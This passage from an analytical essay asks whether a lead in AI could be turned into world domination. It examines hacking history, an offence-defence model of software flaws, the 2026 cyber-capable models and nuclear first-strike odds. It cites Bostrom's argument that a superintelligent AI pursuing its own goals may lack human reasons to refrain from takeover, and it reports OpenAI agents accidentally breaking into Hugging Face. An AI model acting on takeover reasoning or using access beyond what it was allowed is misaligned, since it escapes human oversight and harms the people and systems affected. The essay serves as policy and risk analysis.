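The threats that matter most for ruling the world are therefore the ones that need policing, and whoever did the policing would hold much of the power that people fear. Kokotajlo would give the job to an international body that governs AI development, which he compares to the UN Security Council. Noah Weinberger, a political science student, replied that the United States and China can each veto anything the Council does. Buterin prefers a treaty limiting the most advanced hardware, but he warns that armed forces will push hard for an exemption, which could leave the strongest AI with the organizations best equipped to use it for conquest.

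## What hacking shows about turning AI skill into power

Hacking is a good test of what an actor can gain through skill with computers, because it needs no factories and people have practised it for decades. In 2015 the US government discovered that intruders, whom officials linked to China, had stolen records on more than 21 million people from its personnel agency. That December, hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 people in Ukraine for up to six hours. In 2017 a program called NotPetya, which Western governments blamed on the Russian military, spread from Ukraine to companies around the world and caused roughly $10 billion in damage.

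These attackers stole secrets and caused expensive disruption, but none came to govern anyone as a result. An analysis for the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organization, found that few of the cyber operations it covered from 2000 to 2016 aimed at a dramatic, decisive effect, and few forced an enemy to do anything.

Those who expect more from a superintelligence can reply that nobody has yet held a large, exclusive lead in hacking across all important systems at once. The United States, China, Russia and several other countries have all had skilled hackers at the same time. Each had a limited number of experts and secret ways into other people's computers, so it had to choose its targets. A superintelligence running as a million copies might search most of the world's important software for flaws in a week. The history of hacking is therefore better evidence of what a break-in is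 worth than of how many a superintelligence could carry out.

### Why hackers seldom force governments to give way

The political scientist Erik Gartzke tried to explain this history in *The Myth of Cyberwar* (2013). A state can use force to conquer, by seizing and holding people or territory, or to coerce, by hurting an enemy or threatening to. Hackers cannot occupy a city, so they cannot conquer anything on their own. Gartzke argues that they are also bad at coercion, because the damage they do is usually temporary and because revealing how they can attack helps the target defend itself.

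Gartzke imagines a foreign power that can switch off American mobile phones. If it threatens to do so, American leaders may think it is bluffing. If it proves the threat by switching off some phones, engineers can find the weakness and repair it. Gartzke calls such weapons "use and lose" capabilities and contrasts them with stealth aircraft, which remained nearly as effective after the United States revealed them.

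Gartzke illustrates why temporary damage achieves so little by imagining that Japan's bombs at Pearl Harbor in 1941 could only have disabled American ships for a few days or weeks. Japan would have started a war with a much stronger country and gained almost nothing, unless it had been ready to invade while the ships were out of action. A hacker who shuts down an army's communications likewise needs an army to exploit the confusion. For example, cyberattacks accompanied Russia's ground invasion of Georgia in 2008.

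Anonymity makes coercion harder still. A hidden attacker is safe from retaliation, but its victims can't surrender to someone they can't identify. An actor that wanted to rule through threats would have to reveal who it was, and its victims could then try to bomb or arrest it.

Gartzke was writing about attackers who have a few valuable secrets, and a superintelligence might have thousands. If it knew 500 ways into a country's power stations, it could use one to prove its threat was real and keep the other 499. Gartzke accepts that powerful states can sometimes "reveal and replace" their tools in this way. The damage might also last, if the attacker could strike again as soon as engineers finished repairs. If engineers need two days to restore a power grid after each attack, and the attacker then needs 60 days to find another way in, the grid will be down about 3% of the time. If the attacker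 needs only one day, that rises to two thirds.

A large enough lead could therefore overcome both of Gartzke's objections to coercion, at least for a while. But the victims would adapt. In Ukraine in 2015, crews restored power within hours by driving to the substations and operating the switches by hand. A government facing repeated attacks could go further and disconnect its most important equipment from every network. That would be slow and expensive, but it would leave a hacker much less to attack, and the government could also retaliate with missiles.

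Gartzke's conclusion that hacking mostly helps the strong still seems right. Russia could follow up the 2007 cyberattacks on tiny Estonia with diplomatic and military pressure, but independent hackers attacking Russia would have had no way to follow up. A great power with a monopoly on advanced hacking would be far more dangerous than an AI company with the same monopoly, because the company, like those hackers, has no army.

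### What Stuxnet achieved

Stuxnet, the most famous cyberattack on a physical target, was a computer worm that the United States and Israel apparently built to damage Iran's nuclear programme. It broke centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, at a plant in Natanz. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, reported that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges there in late 2009 or early 2010, roughly a tenth of those installed. Iranian centrifuges often broke anyway, but usually in smaller numbers.

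Analysts disagree about how much this mattered. According to the book *Bytes, Bombs, and Spies* (2018), many people credit Stuxnet with slowing Iran's progress towards a nuclear weapon. In *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013), the political scientist Jon Lindsay concluded more modestly that cyberattacks can slightly increase the power of strong states over weak ones. He also thought that attack is harder and defence easier than most people assume, because such weapons are difficult to build. In a later talk, announced in the Hertie School's *Stuxnet revisited*, he suggested that the worm had influenced ideas about cyber warfare more than it influenced Iranian enrichment.

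Iran replaced the centrifuges and continued to enrich uranium. Israel and the United States bombed Natanz in June 2025, which they probably would not have done if hacking had stopped the enrichment.

Much of the difficulty of building Stuxnet lay in learning about the target. Its makers had to know which equipment the plant used and how the centrifuges behaved, and they reportedly tested the worm on similar machines. A superintelligence might write the program in an afternoon, but it could not work out the layout of a secret factory by reasoning alone. It would have to steal the plans or recruit someone who had seen the place. Lee's point about knowledge scattered among many people applies to sabotage as well as business.

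But a delay can matter much more in a race than it did at Natanz. Iran had years to recover, whereas an AI project that loses two months during an intelligence explosion might never catch up.

### A program with ten flaws

Whether a superintelligence could keep finding new ways into computer systems depends partly on how thoroughly other people have already searched for them. Strategists use the term "offence–defence balance" for how much a defender must spend to stop an attacker who spends a given amount. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked how this balance changes when both sides spend more.

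Their model of hacking concerns zero-days, which are flaws that attackers know about and the software's makers and users do not. Suppose a program contains ten flaws. The defender finds some of them at random and fixes them. The attacker independently finds some at random too, and can use only those that the defender has missed. If there are N flaws in total, the attacker finds A and the defender finds D, then the attacker can expect to have

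A × (N − D) / N

usable flaws. If each side finds five of the ten, for example, the defender has fixed half of everything, so about half of the attacker's five discoveries still work.

The results for a program with ten flaws are as follows:

| Flaws the defender finds | Usable flaws if the attacker finds the same number | Flaws the attacker must find to expect one usable flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
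| 3 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| 7 | 2.1 | 3.3 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 10 |
| 10 | 0 | impossible |

When both sides search very little, they rarely find the same flaws, so extra searching mostly gives the attacker more flaws to use. Once the defender has found more than half of the flaws, further searching by both sides helps the defender. If the defender has found all ten flaws, the attacker gets nothing, however hard it searches. Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in a model of invasions. A wall along half a border does little good because the attacker can go around it, so doubling its length can make it far more than twice as effective.

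AI makes searching for software vulnerabilities cheaper for everyone, which has the same effect in the model as more spending by both sides. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore expect automated searching to help attackers at first and defenders after some point. They don't say where that point is, and they call the short-term effect ambiguous.

An exclusive lead is different because only one side gets better at finding flaws. Suppose a program has ten flaws. If the attacker finds all of them while the defender finds and fixes one, the attacker has nine to use. If the defender had already fixed nine using older tools, the attacker would have only one, despite being much better at searching. Defenders can therefore protect themselves against a future superintelligence by searching thoroughly now, provided their current tools can find the flaws it would use.

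That condition may not hold. Suppose four of the ten flaws are so subtle that only the leader's AI can recognize them. The defenders could fix the other six, but however much they searched, the leader would still have four. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, either side can find any flaw if it tries hard enough, so the model excludes this possibility. Flaws that only one side can recognize are probably the most important difference between a race among similar AIs and a race against a superintelligence.

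Similar AIs are also easier to defend against because, when attackers and defenders tend to find the same flaws, the defender's repairs remove more of what the attacker has found. The shared errors found in studies of AI models make it harder for defenders to catch an attack by using several AIs. But if the attacker's AI has the same blind spots as the defender's, it will also tend to miss the flaws the defender misses.

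In the model, defenders also fix every flaw they find, and nobody introduces new ones. In practice, hospitals and factories run unpatched software for years after its maker has released a fix, and programmers create new flaws every day. Garfinkel and Dafoe think defenders would clearly have the advantage in the long run only if they could find most of their software's flaws faster than new ones appear.

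### How long Anthropic stayed ahead

Anthropic provided something close to a test of these ideas on 7 April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview. According to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, a paper from a Washington research centre, the model had on its own found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic withheld the model from the public and gave selected organizations access through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their software first. It also offered up to $100 million worth of free use.

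This was an attempt to move defenders down the table before attackers had similar tools. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that Anthropic expected other AI companies to need another 6 to 18 months to release a model with comparable abilities.

The first sign that it would take less time came from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) at the end of April. AISI tests models on a simulated attack on a company's network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 out of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then succeeded in 2 out of 10, which is practically a tie given so few attempts. The simulated network had no active defences (The Decoder, *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*), so a real company that was watching for intruders would have been harder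 to attack.

In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen tests into one scale. Most of them measured how well a model can exploit a flaw once someone has found it. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% range 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5). Epoch AI explains that some of the apparent ties between the two models came from testing an early version of Mythos, which was weaker than the one Anthropic gave to its partners, and that other tests were too easy to separate them.

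By July, OpenAI had caught up with the stronger version, at least on the 32-step attack. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did better on it than Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic's improved successor to Mythos Preview. Anthropic's lead had lasted less than four months from the April announcement, although Anthropic had already been using the model privately for some time.

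On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could no longer rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the "Critical" level in its safety rules. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected, important systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI confirmed that Astra met this standard. The model had scored 100% on a test of exploiting known flaws, and during another test it had found and used two unknown ones. OpenAI planned to offer the most advanced hacking abilities only to a small group of testers at first, and later to more defenders.

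The best open-weight models were further behind. On narrow hacking tasks, AISI put the gap at four or five months, down from between six and ten months in 2025. On the full simulated attack, the gap was about seven months. In tests by NIST, the US government's standards institute, the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the 32 steps on average, while the leading American models reached step 28.5. The best earlier open-weight model had reached step 11. AISI warned that these gaps might not predict how long open models would take to match a sudden jump like the one Mythos made.

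### What the defenders found

It is less clear how much better Mythos was at finding flaws. Epoch AI found that the number of serious flaws disclosed by 21 large organizations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said that models like Mythos had done a year's worth of security testing in less than three weeks.

But the organizations were also spending far more on searching than before, so older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. The start-up AISLE reported that even some small open models could recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had used to advertise Mythos. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at this work, and that Mythos's main advantages were that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at telling which flaws were serious.

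Mythos found one minor flaw in curl, a widely used program for transferring data, and raised four false alarms. Curl's code is among the most thoroughly checked in the world, and its developers had already searched it with several AI tools. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's terms, curl seems to be near the bottom of the table, where even a much better searcher finds little. The surge in disclosures of flaws in other programs suggests that most software is nearer the top.

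This is encouraging evidence that defenders can run out of flaws to fix, but Mythos is not a superintelligence. We can't tell whether it failed to find more flaws in curl because few were left or because the rest were too subtle for it.

Anthropic's behaviour also limits what we can conclude about an actor that wants to dominate the world. Anthropic announced its discovery and used its lead to help others repair their software. Such an actor would have kept the model secret and collected flaws, and nobody else would have known to hurry. How long its lead would last depends on how soon rivals develop similar abilities on their own, which OpenAI did within months.

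### Hacking tools in many hands

Epoch AI reports that some sceptics pointed to the launch of GPT-5.5, which had not led to a catastrophe although the model seemed about as good at hacking as Mythos. This is weak evidence that such models are harmless, because OpenAI had added safeguards against misuse and defenders could use the model too. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* explains that OpenAI and Anthropic also limited access to the stronger abilities of Mythos and GPT-5.6 Sol, and that open-weight models had not yet reached that level.

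A hack can be very profitable without giving the attacker authority over other people. In February 2025 hackers stole about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, and the FBI blamed North Korea. The theft was worth about 5% of North Korea's annual output, which is perhaps $30 billion, but it did not extend the government's rule beyond the country's borders.

None of this is evidence about a monopoly. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5, some large software companies were already searching their own systems for vulnerabilities with a better model, Mythos Preview. If one actor had the only superintelligence, everyone else would instead be defending themselves with weaker tools. Anthropic held a lead of this kind for a few months in spring 2026, but it never attacked anyone, and its lead was tiny compared with the one Bostrom and Aschenbrenner have in mind.

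### What hacking could add to other routes to power

Hackers struggle to rule anyone directly, so hacking would matter most to an actor that was also pursuing power by other means. Gartzke and Lindsay treat cyberattacks in general as a complement to other kinds of power, but their *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (2016) warns that attacks on nuclear command systems during a crisis could make nuclear war more likely.

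Hacking could raise money, as the Bybit theft shows. But the largest AI data centres cost tens of billions of dollars each, and a leading company or a rich government can raise that much legally from investors or taxpayers. Stolen money would make more difference to an actor without those sources, such as a state under sanctions or a small group that has secretly gained control of a company's AI. The theft would also attract attention, since investigators can trace stolen cryptocurrency from one account to another.

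The leader could also steal its rivals' research, and it would be better at stealing than they are, although people usually worry about a follower stealing the leader's model. In Kokotajlo's model of projects that hoard their discoveries, a leader that could read its rivals' files would have all their discoveries as well as its own. It would also know how far behind they were, and so how long it could safely wait. The theft would prolong its lead without visible aggression, and the victims might never learn of it.

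Sabotage could widen the gap further, though governments might not dare to order it. An attack that delayed a rival by three months would turn an eight-month lead into an eleven-month one. The attack might not need to destroy anything. After its agents accidentally broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks to improve its security, and it did not restart one large training run until 28 August. A rival that suspected an intruder might have to pause training too, and would lose time even if it found nothing.

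These methods would work best against projects connected to the outside world. A government that knew its AI project was a target could isolate the computers, vet the staff and keep offline copies of important files. Stuxnet reached a plant that was cut off from the internet, apparently on portable drives, so isolation isn't a complete defence. But isolation would force the attacker to rely on human agents, who work far more slowly than software.

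The largest change would come if armed forces handed most of their fighting to machines. Gartzke's argument depends on a distinction between computers, which a hacker can seize, and soldiers, who have to take and hold ground. An army of human soldiers can still fight, if badly, when its communications fail. But if an army consists mostly of drones and robots that obey orders sent over a network, whoever controls the network may control the army. A company with no troops could acquire some this way. Finnveden's idea of equipping different units with systems from different companies would help here too if the systems ran on separate networks, because an attacker would have to break into all of them at once.

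## Whether nuclear deterrence would still work

Nine countries have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. An actor trying to rule the world would have to overcome any that resisted, and an army of robots might not be enough, because a government that was losing to the robots could still destroy the attacker's cities.

In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) consider whether deterrence survives artificial general intelligence (AGI) more important than who wins the AI race. They define AGI as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. They argue that the winner of the race will not rule the world if deterrence survives, but that a country whose AI can disable everyone else's nuclear weapons can dictate terms to the rest. They are unsure which will happen.

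### Why a much richer state has to hold back

A state has a second-strike capability if it can still retaliate with nuclear weapons after an enemy strikes first. The size of its arsenal matters less than how many weapons would survive and reach their targets. The United States has missiles in hardened silos, missiles on submarines, and nuclear bombers. Russia and China have all three and also move missiles around on large trucks, while Britain relies on submarines alone.

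In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence (probably)*, Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Lalwani, a former White House official, explained why this capability would probably survive AI. Winter-Levy said that nuclear weapons turn a contest of strength into a contest of nerves, which the side that cares more about the outcome tends to win. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's. The United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's economic strength, yet they cannot make the North Korean government give up anything it considers vital. If a thousandfold advantage gives them so little leverage, extra wealth from AI may not add much.

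The leader would therefore have to defeat the second strike itself. Winter-Levy and Lalwani describe three ways to do this. The leader could find and destroy all of a rival's weapons at once, which strategists call a "splendid" first strike. It could disable the networks that carry the order to retaliate. Or it could build defences good enough to intercept the rival's missiles. It could also combine these methods, so that each covered the others' failures.

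### Finding every submarine

Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. Seawater blocks radar almost completely, so navies mostly listen for them, and modern nuclear submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide. AI might pick out faint traces by combining data from thousands of sensors. But Winter-Levy notes that a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker who finds nearly all the submarines may still lose its largest cities.

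Suppose a country has ten submarines at sea, and an attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each one. If the ten outcomes are independent, the attacker's chance of destroying them all is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%. To be 99% sure of destroying all ten, the attacker needs a 99.9% chance against each.

A simple model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows how high these odds must be before an attack makes sense. Let π be the chance that a first strike succeeds, D the damage from retaliation if it fails, and I the cost of attempting it. The attack is worthwhile only if the value of winning is greater than

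(I + (1 − π) × D) / π

The table applies this to the ten submarines, leaving out the cost of the attempt.

| Chance of destroying each submarine | Chance of destroying all ten | Least that victory must be worth, relative to the damage from retaliation |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 187% |
| 95% | 60% | 67% |
| 99% | 90% | 11% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 1% |

Even with a 99% chance of success, a government should not attack if losing its cities would be more than about a hundred times as bad as ruling the world would be good. The same paper claims that this reasoning fails in a race to AGI, because the loser could not strike back. But the paper assumes that AGI brings absolute domination in every field, so its claim is not evidence about whether nuclear deterrence would prevent such domination.

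Real failures would probably be correlated, since a decoy that fools the attacker's sensors for one submarine may fool them for all ten. If all ten outcomes always went the same way, the attacker would have a 95% chance of complete success, compared with about 60% if they were independent, and a 5% chance of destroying no submarines at all. The attacker also could not verify the 95% figure, because nobody can rehearse a first strike against another country's real submarines. If there is a 10% chance that the defender has found a way to fool the whole detection system, the attacker cannot be more than 90% sure of success, however many sensors of the same kind it adds.

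Specialists disagree about how close to perfect a first strike must be. According to Winter-Levy, most academics think destroying 90% of Russia's weapons would achieve little, because the other 10% would devastate the United States. American policy, however, has long treated losing two cities as very different from losing twenty. On that view, AI could make a first strike more tempting even if some weapons would survive it.

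Two recent studies conclude that submarines will stay hidden. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, expects American, Russian and Chinese missile submarines to remain a reliable means of retaliation for at least 20 years. Russia and China keep theirs fairly close to home, where it is easier to deploy new sensors and underwater drones to protect submarines than to hunt them. Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, finds that only one of the technologies people worry about, AI that analyses underwater sound, would improve detection, and only gradually.

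These studies are good evidence about the next few years, but an intelligence explosion could fit decades of research into much less time. Faster research might find a way to detect submarines that nobody has considered, though it would not make seawater transparent to radar. Submarines have been vulnerable before. According to the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a 2017 summary of work by political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, the United States at times trailed every Soviet missile submarine on patrol.

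### Trucks, bunkers and interceptors

Missiles on trucks seem easier for AI to find. The United States probably collects far more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine, and an AI could search all of them for launchers. But the defender can respond cheaply by hanging nets over roads, building dummy launchers or driving the real ones faster. Lieber and Press recall that the coalition had enormous difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, which is Aschenbrenner's main example of a decisive technological lead. They add that sensors have improved greatly since then.

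Disabling a rival's command system would also be difficult. The American system has more than 150 parts, and some command bunkers lie about 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon. Even destroying the leadership might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister with instructions to follow if the country has been destroyed. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", to retaliate automatically if its leaders were dead.

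Winter-Levy considers hacking the most plausible threat to these systems and the hardest to assess. Hacking might delay retaliation long enough for the attacker to find more of the victim's weapons, but a victim that discovered the intrusion might think a first strike had begun. Goldstein and Salib add that nuclear weapons can work with technology from the 1950s and are not connected to a network, so an attacker could not hack them directly and would have to attack the systems that transmit orders.

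Missile defence has the worst record of the three methods. Most land-based missiles take about half an hour to fly between the United States and Russia or China, and they can release decoys that are much cheaper than interceptors. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale puts the current American defence at 44 interceptors, each with a 55% chance of hitting its target. If misses were independent, firing four interceptors at each missile would give a 96% chance of stopping it. Eleven missiles would then use up the stock, and there would still be a 37% chance that at least one got through.

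### How AI could open a window

Pimpale agrees that all this is beyond any country today, but thinks the main obstacle is cost, which AI could lower. The study is set in the mid-2030s, when either the United States or China is well ahead in AI. The leader's AI can do most office work and programming but is not necessarily superintelligent. The leader uses it to build sensors, satellites and interceptors far more cheaply than anyone can now. Pimpale estimates that the leader could be ready for a successful first strike two to five years after gaining a sufficient lead in AI, but does not say how large that lead would have to be.

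In this scenario, the first strike only has to reduce the victim's arsenal to perhaps a few dozen missiles, which a large defensive system could then intercept. Pimpale thinks stopping an intact Russian or Chinese arsenal would probably remain impossible.

Lieber and Press reached a similar conclusion before modern AI, which gives it some independent support. According to the Belfer Center summary, a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9% chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about 90% by 2017. Better sensors were also making hidden weapons easier to find. Lieber and Press still thought strong countries could protect their arsenals, but expected weaker ones to struggle. In a 2018 letter, the MIT scientists Carr and MacDonald objected that improving technology does not prove a new era has begun, and asked for much stronger evidence.

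*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) compares the costs of missiles and interceptors. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the side building missiles can always afford to overwhelm the defence. If AI cuts the cost of an interceptor to $100,000 and the rival's missiles still cost $1 million, the defence wins the competition.

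This example needs a hundredfold fall in the interceptor's cost, but Pimpale forecasts only a tenfold fall, which would bring it down to $1 million, the same price as the missile. Pimpale could reply that if a first strike destroys nine in ten missiles, the rival has to spend $10 million on ten missiles for each one that survives to be intercepted. But the leader must also pay for the weapons that destroy the other nine, and the rival can add cheap decoys to the missile that survives.

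Even the tenfold fall in costs is uncertain. Pimpale cites the accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly, which spend 28–48% of their money on research and development and another 21–22% on administration and sales. If AI made both free, total costs would fall by between a half and two thirds. To cut costs tenfold, the companies would also have to save most of what they spend on making and launching their products, and some of that pays for welders and materials. But Pimpale points out that the price of the parts they buy also includes a lot of engineering work. For example, an instrument that tells a satellite which way it is facing can cost over $100,000, although its components may cost only a few thousand.

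Pimpale also expects radar satellites and lasers to help find submarines. Sanchez had already examined both for a talk at MIT, *Assessing the SSBN Detection Capabilities of Emerging Technologies*, and concluded that they would need advances far beyond what seems plausible in the foreseeable future. Cheaper satellites would not solve this if each one still couldn't detect a submarine.

### AI that helps the defender hide

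Edward Geist, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, argues that AI may help the hiding side more than the searching side. In *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), he proposes "fog-of-war machines". Karadeniz (2025), reviewing the book, describes these as deception systems that combine techniques such as AI-generated fakes, false signals and tricks against radar. An attacker with more sensors would then collect more false information too.

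*Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (Lin 2025), another review of the book, explains why Geist doubts that more data would solve the problem. To use unreliable data, the attacker needs a theory of which reports to ignore, and it cannot get that theory from the same data. More data also makes the calculation larger, and in the worst cases it grows so fast that no computer could finish it in time to be useful.

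The second argument is weaker. Lin points out that real situations may be much easier than the worst case, and an approximate answer often takes far less computing. An approximate answer might be good enough for an ordinary battle, but not for a first strike that fails if it misses one submarine.

Deception is a stronger argument because the defender knows which launchers are real. It can use its own sensors to compare a decoy with a real launcher, and improve the decoy until its own AI can't tell them apart. The attacker can't run this test because it doesn't know which of the objects it has photographed are real. But a superintelligence might notice differences that the defender's weaker AI had missed, and the defender would not find out until the attack.

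### Whether defenders could adapt in time

Winter-Levy compares how fast a lead in AI turns into a military advantage with how fast the threatened states adapt. If they adapt more slowly, a dangerous period follows. For example, the Soviet Union was slow to make its submarines quieter between the 1960s and the 1980s. The US Navy tracked them well during those years, but never well enough for a first strike that would have left the Soviet Union unable to retaliate with nuclear weapons.

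Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect defenders to keep up because many countermeasures are simple. Building dummy trucks, for example, doesn't require the world's best AI. Pimpale expects the leader in AI to answer each countermeasure faster and at lower cost than the defender can devise the next one. In the Cold War, both superpowers eventually found the arms race too expensive and agreed to limits. If AI cuts only one side's costs, that side has less reason to agree to them.

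Deterrence also depends on which preparations rivals can see. An AI could get much better at reading satellite images without leaving a visible trace, so rivals might not know that their trucks had become easy to find. But they would notice the enormous number of interceptors that Pimpale's plan requires in space. Pimpale admits that missile defence is hard to build secretly and allows three to five years for it. This is a serious weakness in the plan. The leader could make its secret preparations quickly, but it would still need the interceptors to stop any missiles that survived its first strike.

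Rivals could use those years to build more missiles, as the Soviet Union did when the United States planned a missile defence in the 1980s. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026. Rivals might also attack the leader's data centres. In peacetime, Russia and China keep most of their mobile launchers in garrisons and many of their submarines in port, but they could disperse them within days if they felt threatened.

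Both sides of this debate mostly assume AI short of superintelligence. The leader Pimpale describes has very good AI workers, and Lalwani says that AI improving from below human level to far above it within weeks or months "could really change the calculus". If a superintelligence could finish the defences in six months instead of three to five years, rivals would have time to disperse their weapons but not to build many more. They would have to keep the launchers on the road and the submarines at sea indefinitely, while the leader got better at finding them.

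A desperate government could also make a threat that no missile defence could stop. Goldstein and Salib suggest that it might hide a stockpile of nuclear weapons in a remote place and promise to set them all off if it were about to fall. Enough explosions would damage the climate for the attacker too. But they would hurt the government's own people first, so the attacker might not believe the threat.

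Many of these adaptations would make an accidental war more likely. A government that feared losing its leaders in the first minutes might let junior officers launch weapons, or build a new Dead Hand. Horowitz (2026) finds that nuclear states seem less likely to use AI in dangerous ways when they are confident in their second strike. *Against racing to AGI* notes that the mere impression that a rival can find a state's weapons would undermine deterrence. An actor that only appeared close to being able to destroy its rivals' weapons in a first strike might therefore cause a nuclear war without gaining control over the world.

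### The American monopoly

Winter-Levy gives several reasons why the United States did not use its nuclear monopoly of 1945–49 to dominate the world. American leaders thought the public would not tolerate a surprise nuclear attack on the Soviet Union, which had recently been an ally. They also did not want to fight another war or have the world see them as the aggressor.

American leaders also had less power than the word "monopoly" suggests. According to figures the government released decades later, the United States had two bombs at the end of 1945, nine a year later and about 50 in 1948. Its bombers would have needed foreign bases to reach many Soviet targets, and the Soviet army could have marched into Western Europe. The decision not to use the monopoly against the Soviet Union is therefore weak evidence about what a leader who could win easily would do, partly because using it might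 not have worked.

The United States tried to stop other countries from building the bomb. Under the Baruch Plan of 1946, an international authority would have controlled dangerous nuclear activities everywhere, and the United States would have given up its own bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, partly because the Americans would have kept their bombs in the meantime.

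American officials also thought they had more time than they did. In July 1949 the CIA judged that the Soviet Union would most probably have a bomb in mid-1953, but the Soviets tested one in August 1949. A leader in AI could make the same mistake and wait too long to use its advantage, or it could attack because it wrongly believed that a rival was about to catch up.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom discusses the American nuclear monopoly and lists reasons why a human organization might not use a decisive advantage. Its members may be content with less than the whole world, or follow moral rules that forbid conquest whatever the gain. They may be unsure that the plan would work, or unable to agree on it. A takeover may also require too great a sacrifice. Bostrom argues that a superintelligent AI pursuing its own goals might have none of these reasons to hold back.

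If the AI is obedient, the first two reasons depend on the person giving it orders. A president who thinks conquest is wrong won't necessarily change their mind because an AI could make it easy. But the other three could become much weaker. The AI could produce better evidence that the plan would work, machines could replace officers who refused to take part, and good defences could reduce the expected losses. Pimpale adds that more accurate missiles could carry much smaller warheads, which might reduce a first strike's death toll from millions to tens of thousands.

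The leader would still have to trust the AI's calculations. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI that claimed to know with complete certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons were. A president today probably would not, but one who had watched the AI make correct predictions for several years might, even though the attack itself would not have been rehearsed.

Rulers also differ in how much retaliation they would accept. In the discussion under the online essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, its author warns that once machines run the economy, rulers who are personally safe may become more willing to risk their civilians' lives. In the model of a first strike, a ruler who cares less about retaliation needs less certainty before attacking. American restraint in the 1940s is therefore weak evidence of how a dictator with an automated economy and a deep bunker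 would act.

### What nuclear weapons would not protect

More than 180 countries have no nuclear weapons. Some have nuclear-armed allies, but an ally may not risk its own cities to defend them. American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine because, as Goldstein and Salib put it, the stakes for Americans were not high enough to risk a Russian counterstrike. They expect that a country far ahead in AI could win a series of such wars without attacking a nuclear power directly.

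A leader could gain control of much of the world in this way. It might also gain leverage over its nuclear-armed rivals, because some of the companies that matter most to AI are in places without nuclear weapons of their own. TSMC, which makes most of the best AI chips, is Taiwanese, and ASML, the only maker of the machines needed to produce them, is Dutch. A rival that lost access to both could still protect its territory but might fall further behind in AI. The leader would not control that rival's government, so it would not yet dominate the world.

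The smaller nuclear powers would be less secure than the large ones. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that the United States probably could not disarm China, which has its own advanced AI, but that countries with few warheads and little AI would be much easier to overcome. Their alliances might protect them. Pimpale notes that an attack on a NATO member could bring in other members' nuclear weapons, so the leader might have to defeat several arsenals at once.

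Deterrence is also less useful against slow pressure. A leader could make a series of demands, each too small to justify a nuclear war, until the rival had given up most of what it wanted to protect. The leader would still be taking a risk, because nobody knows which demand would provoke a war. A rival might also become poor by comparison, as in the essay's example of a Russia without advanced AI while the American and Chinese economies grow rapidly. The Soviet Union had tens of thousands of nuclear warheads when it collapsed in 1991, but they could not fix its economy or hold it together. North Korea's government, however, has kept power for decades despite extreme poverty.

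Nuclear weapons give almost no protection against a seizure of power at home. In August 1991, Soviet officials who opposed Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms held him at his holiday home in Crimea and cut him off from his briefcase for ordering a nuclear launch. The coup failed after three days, mainly because crowds in Moscow resisted and military units refused to attack them. If it had succeeded, the plotters would have controlled the Soviet arsenal, and foreign governments would have been too afraid of it to remove them by force.

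## Whether rival states would act before the lead became decisive

A government that fears domination has its best chance of preventing it before the leader finishes building its superintelligence. In political science, balance-of-power theory has long held that one state rarely comes to dominate a group of states, because the others see the danger in time and resist. They form alliances against the strongest state, or build up their own forces and copy its methods. Modern European history seems to fit, since coalitions defeated both Napoleon and Hitler.

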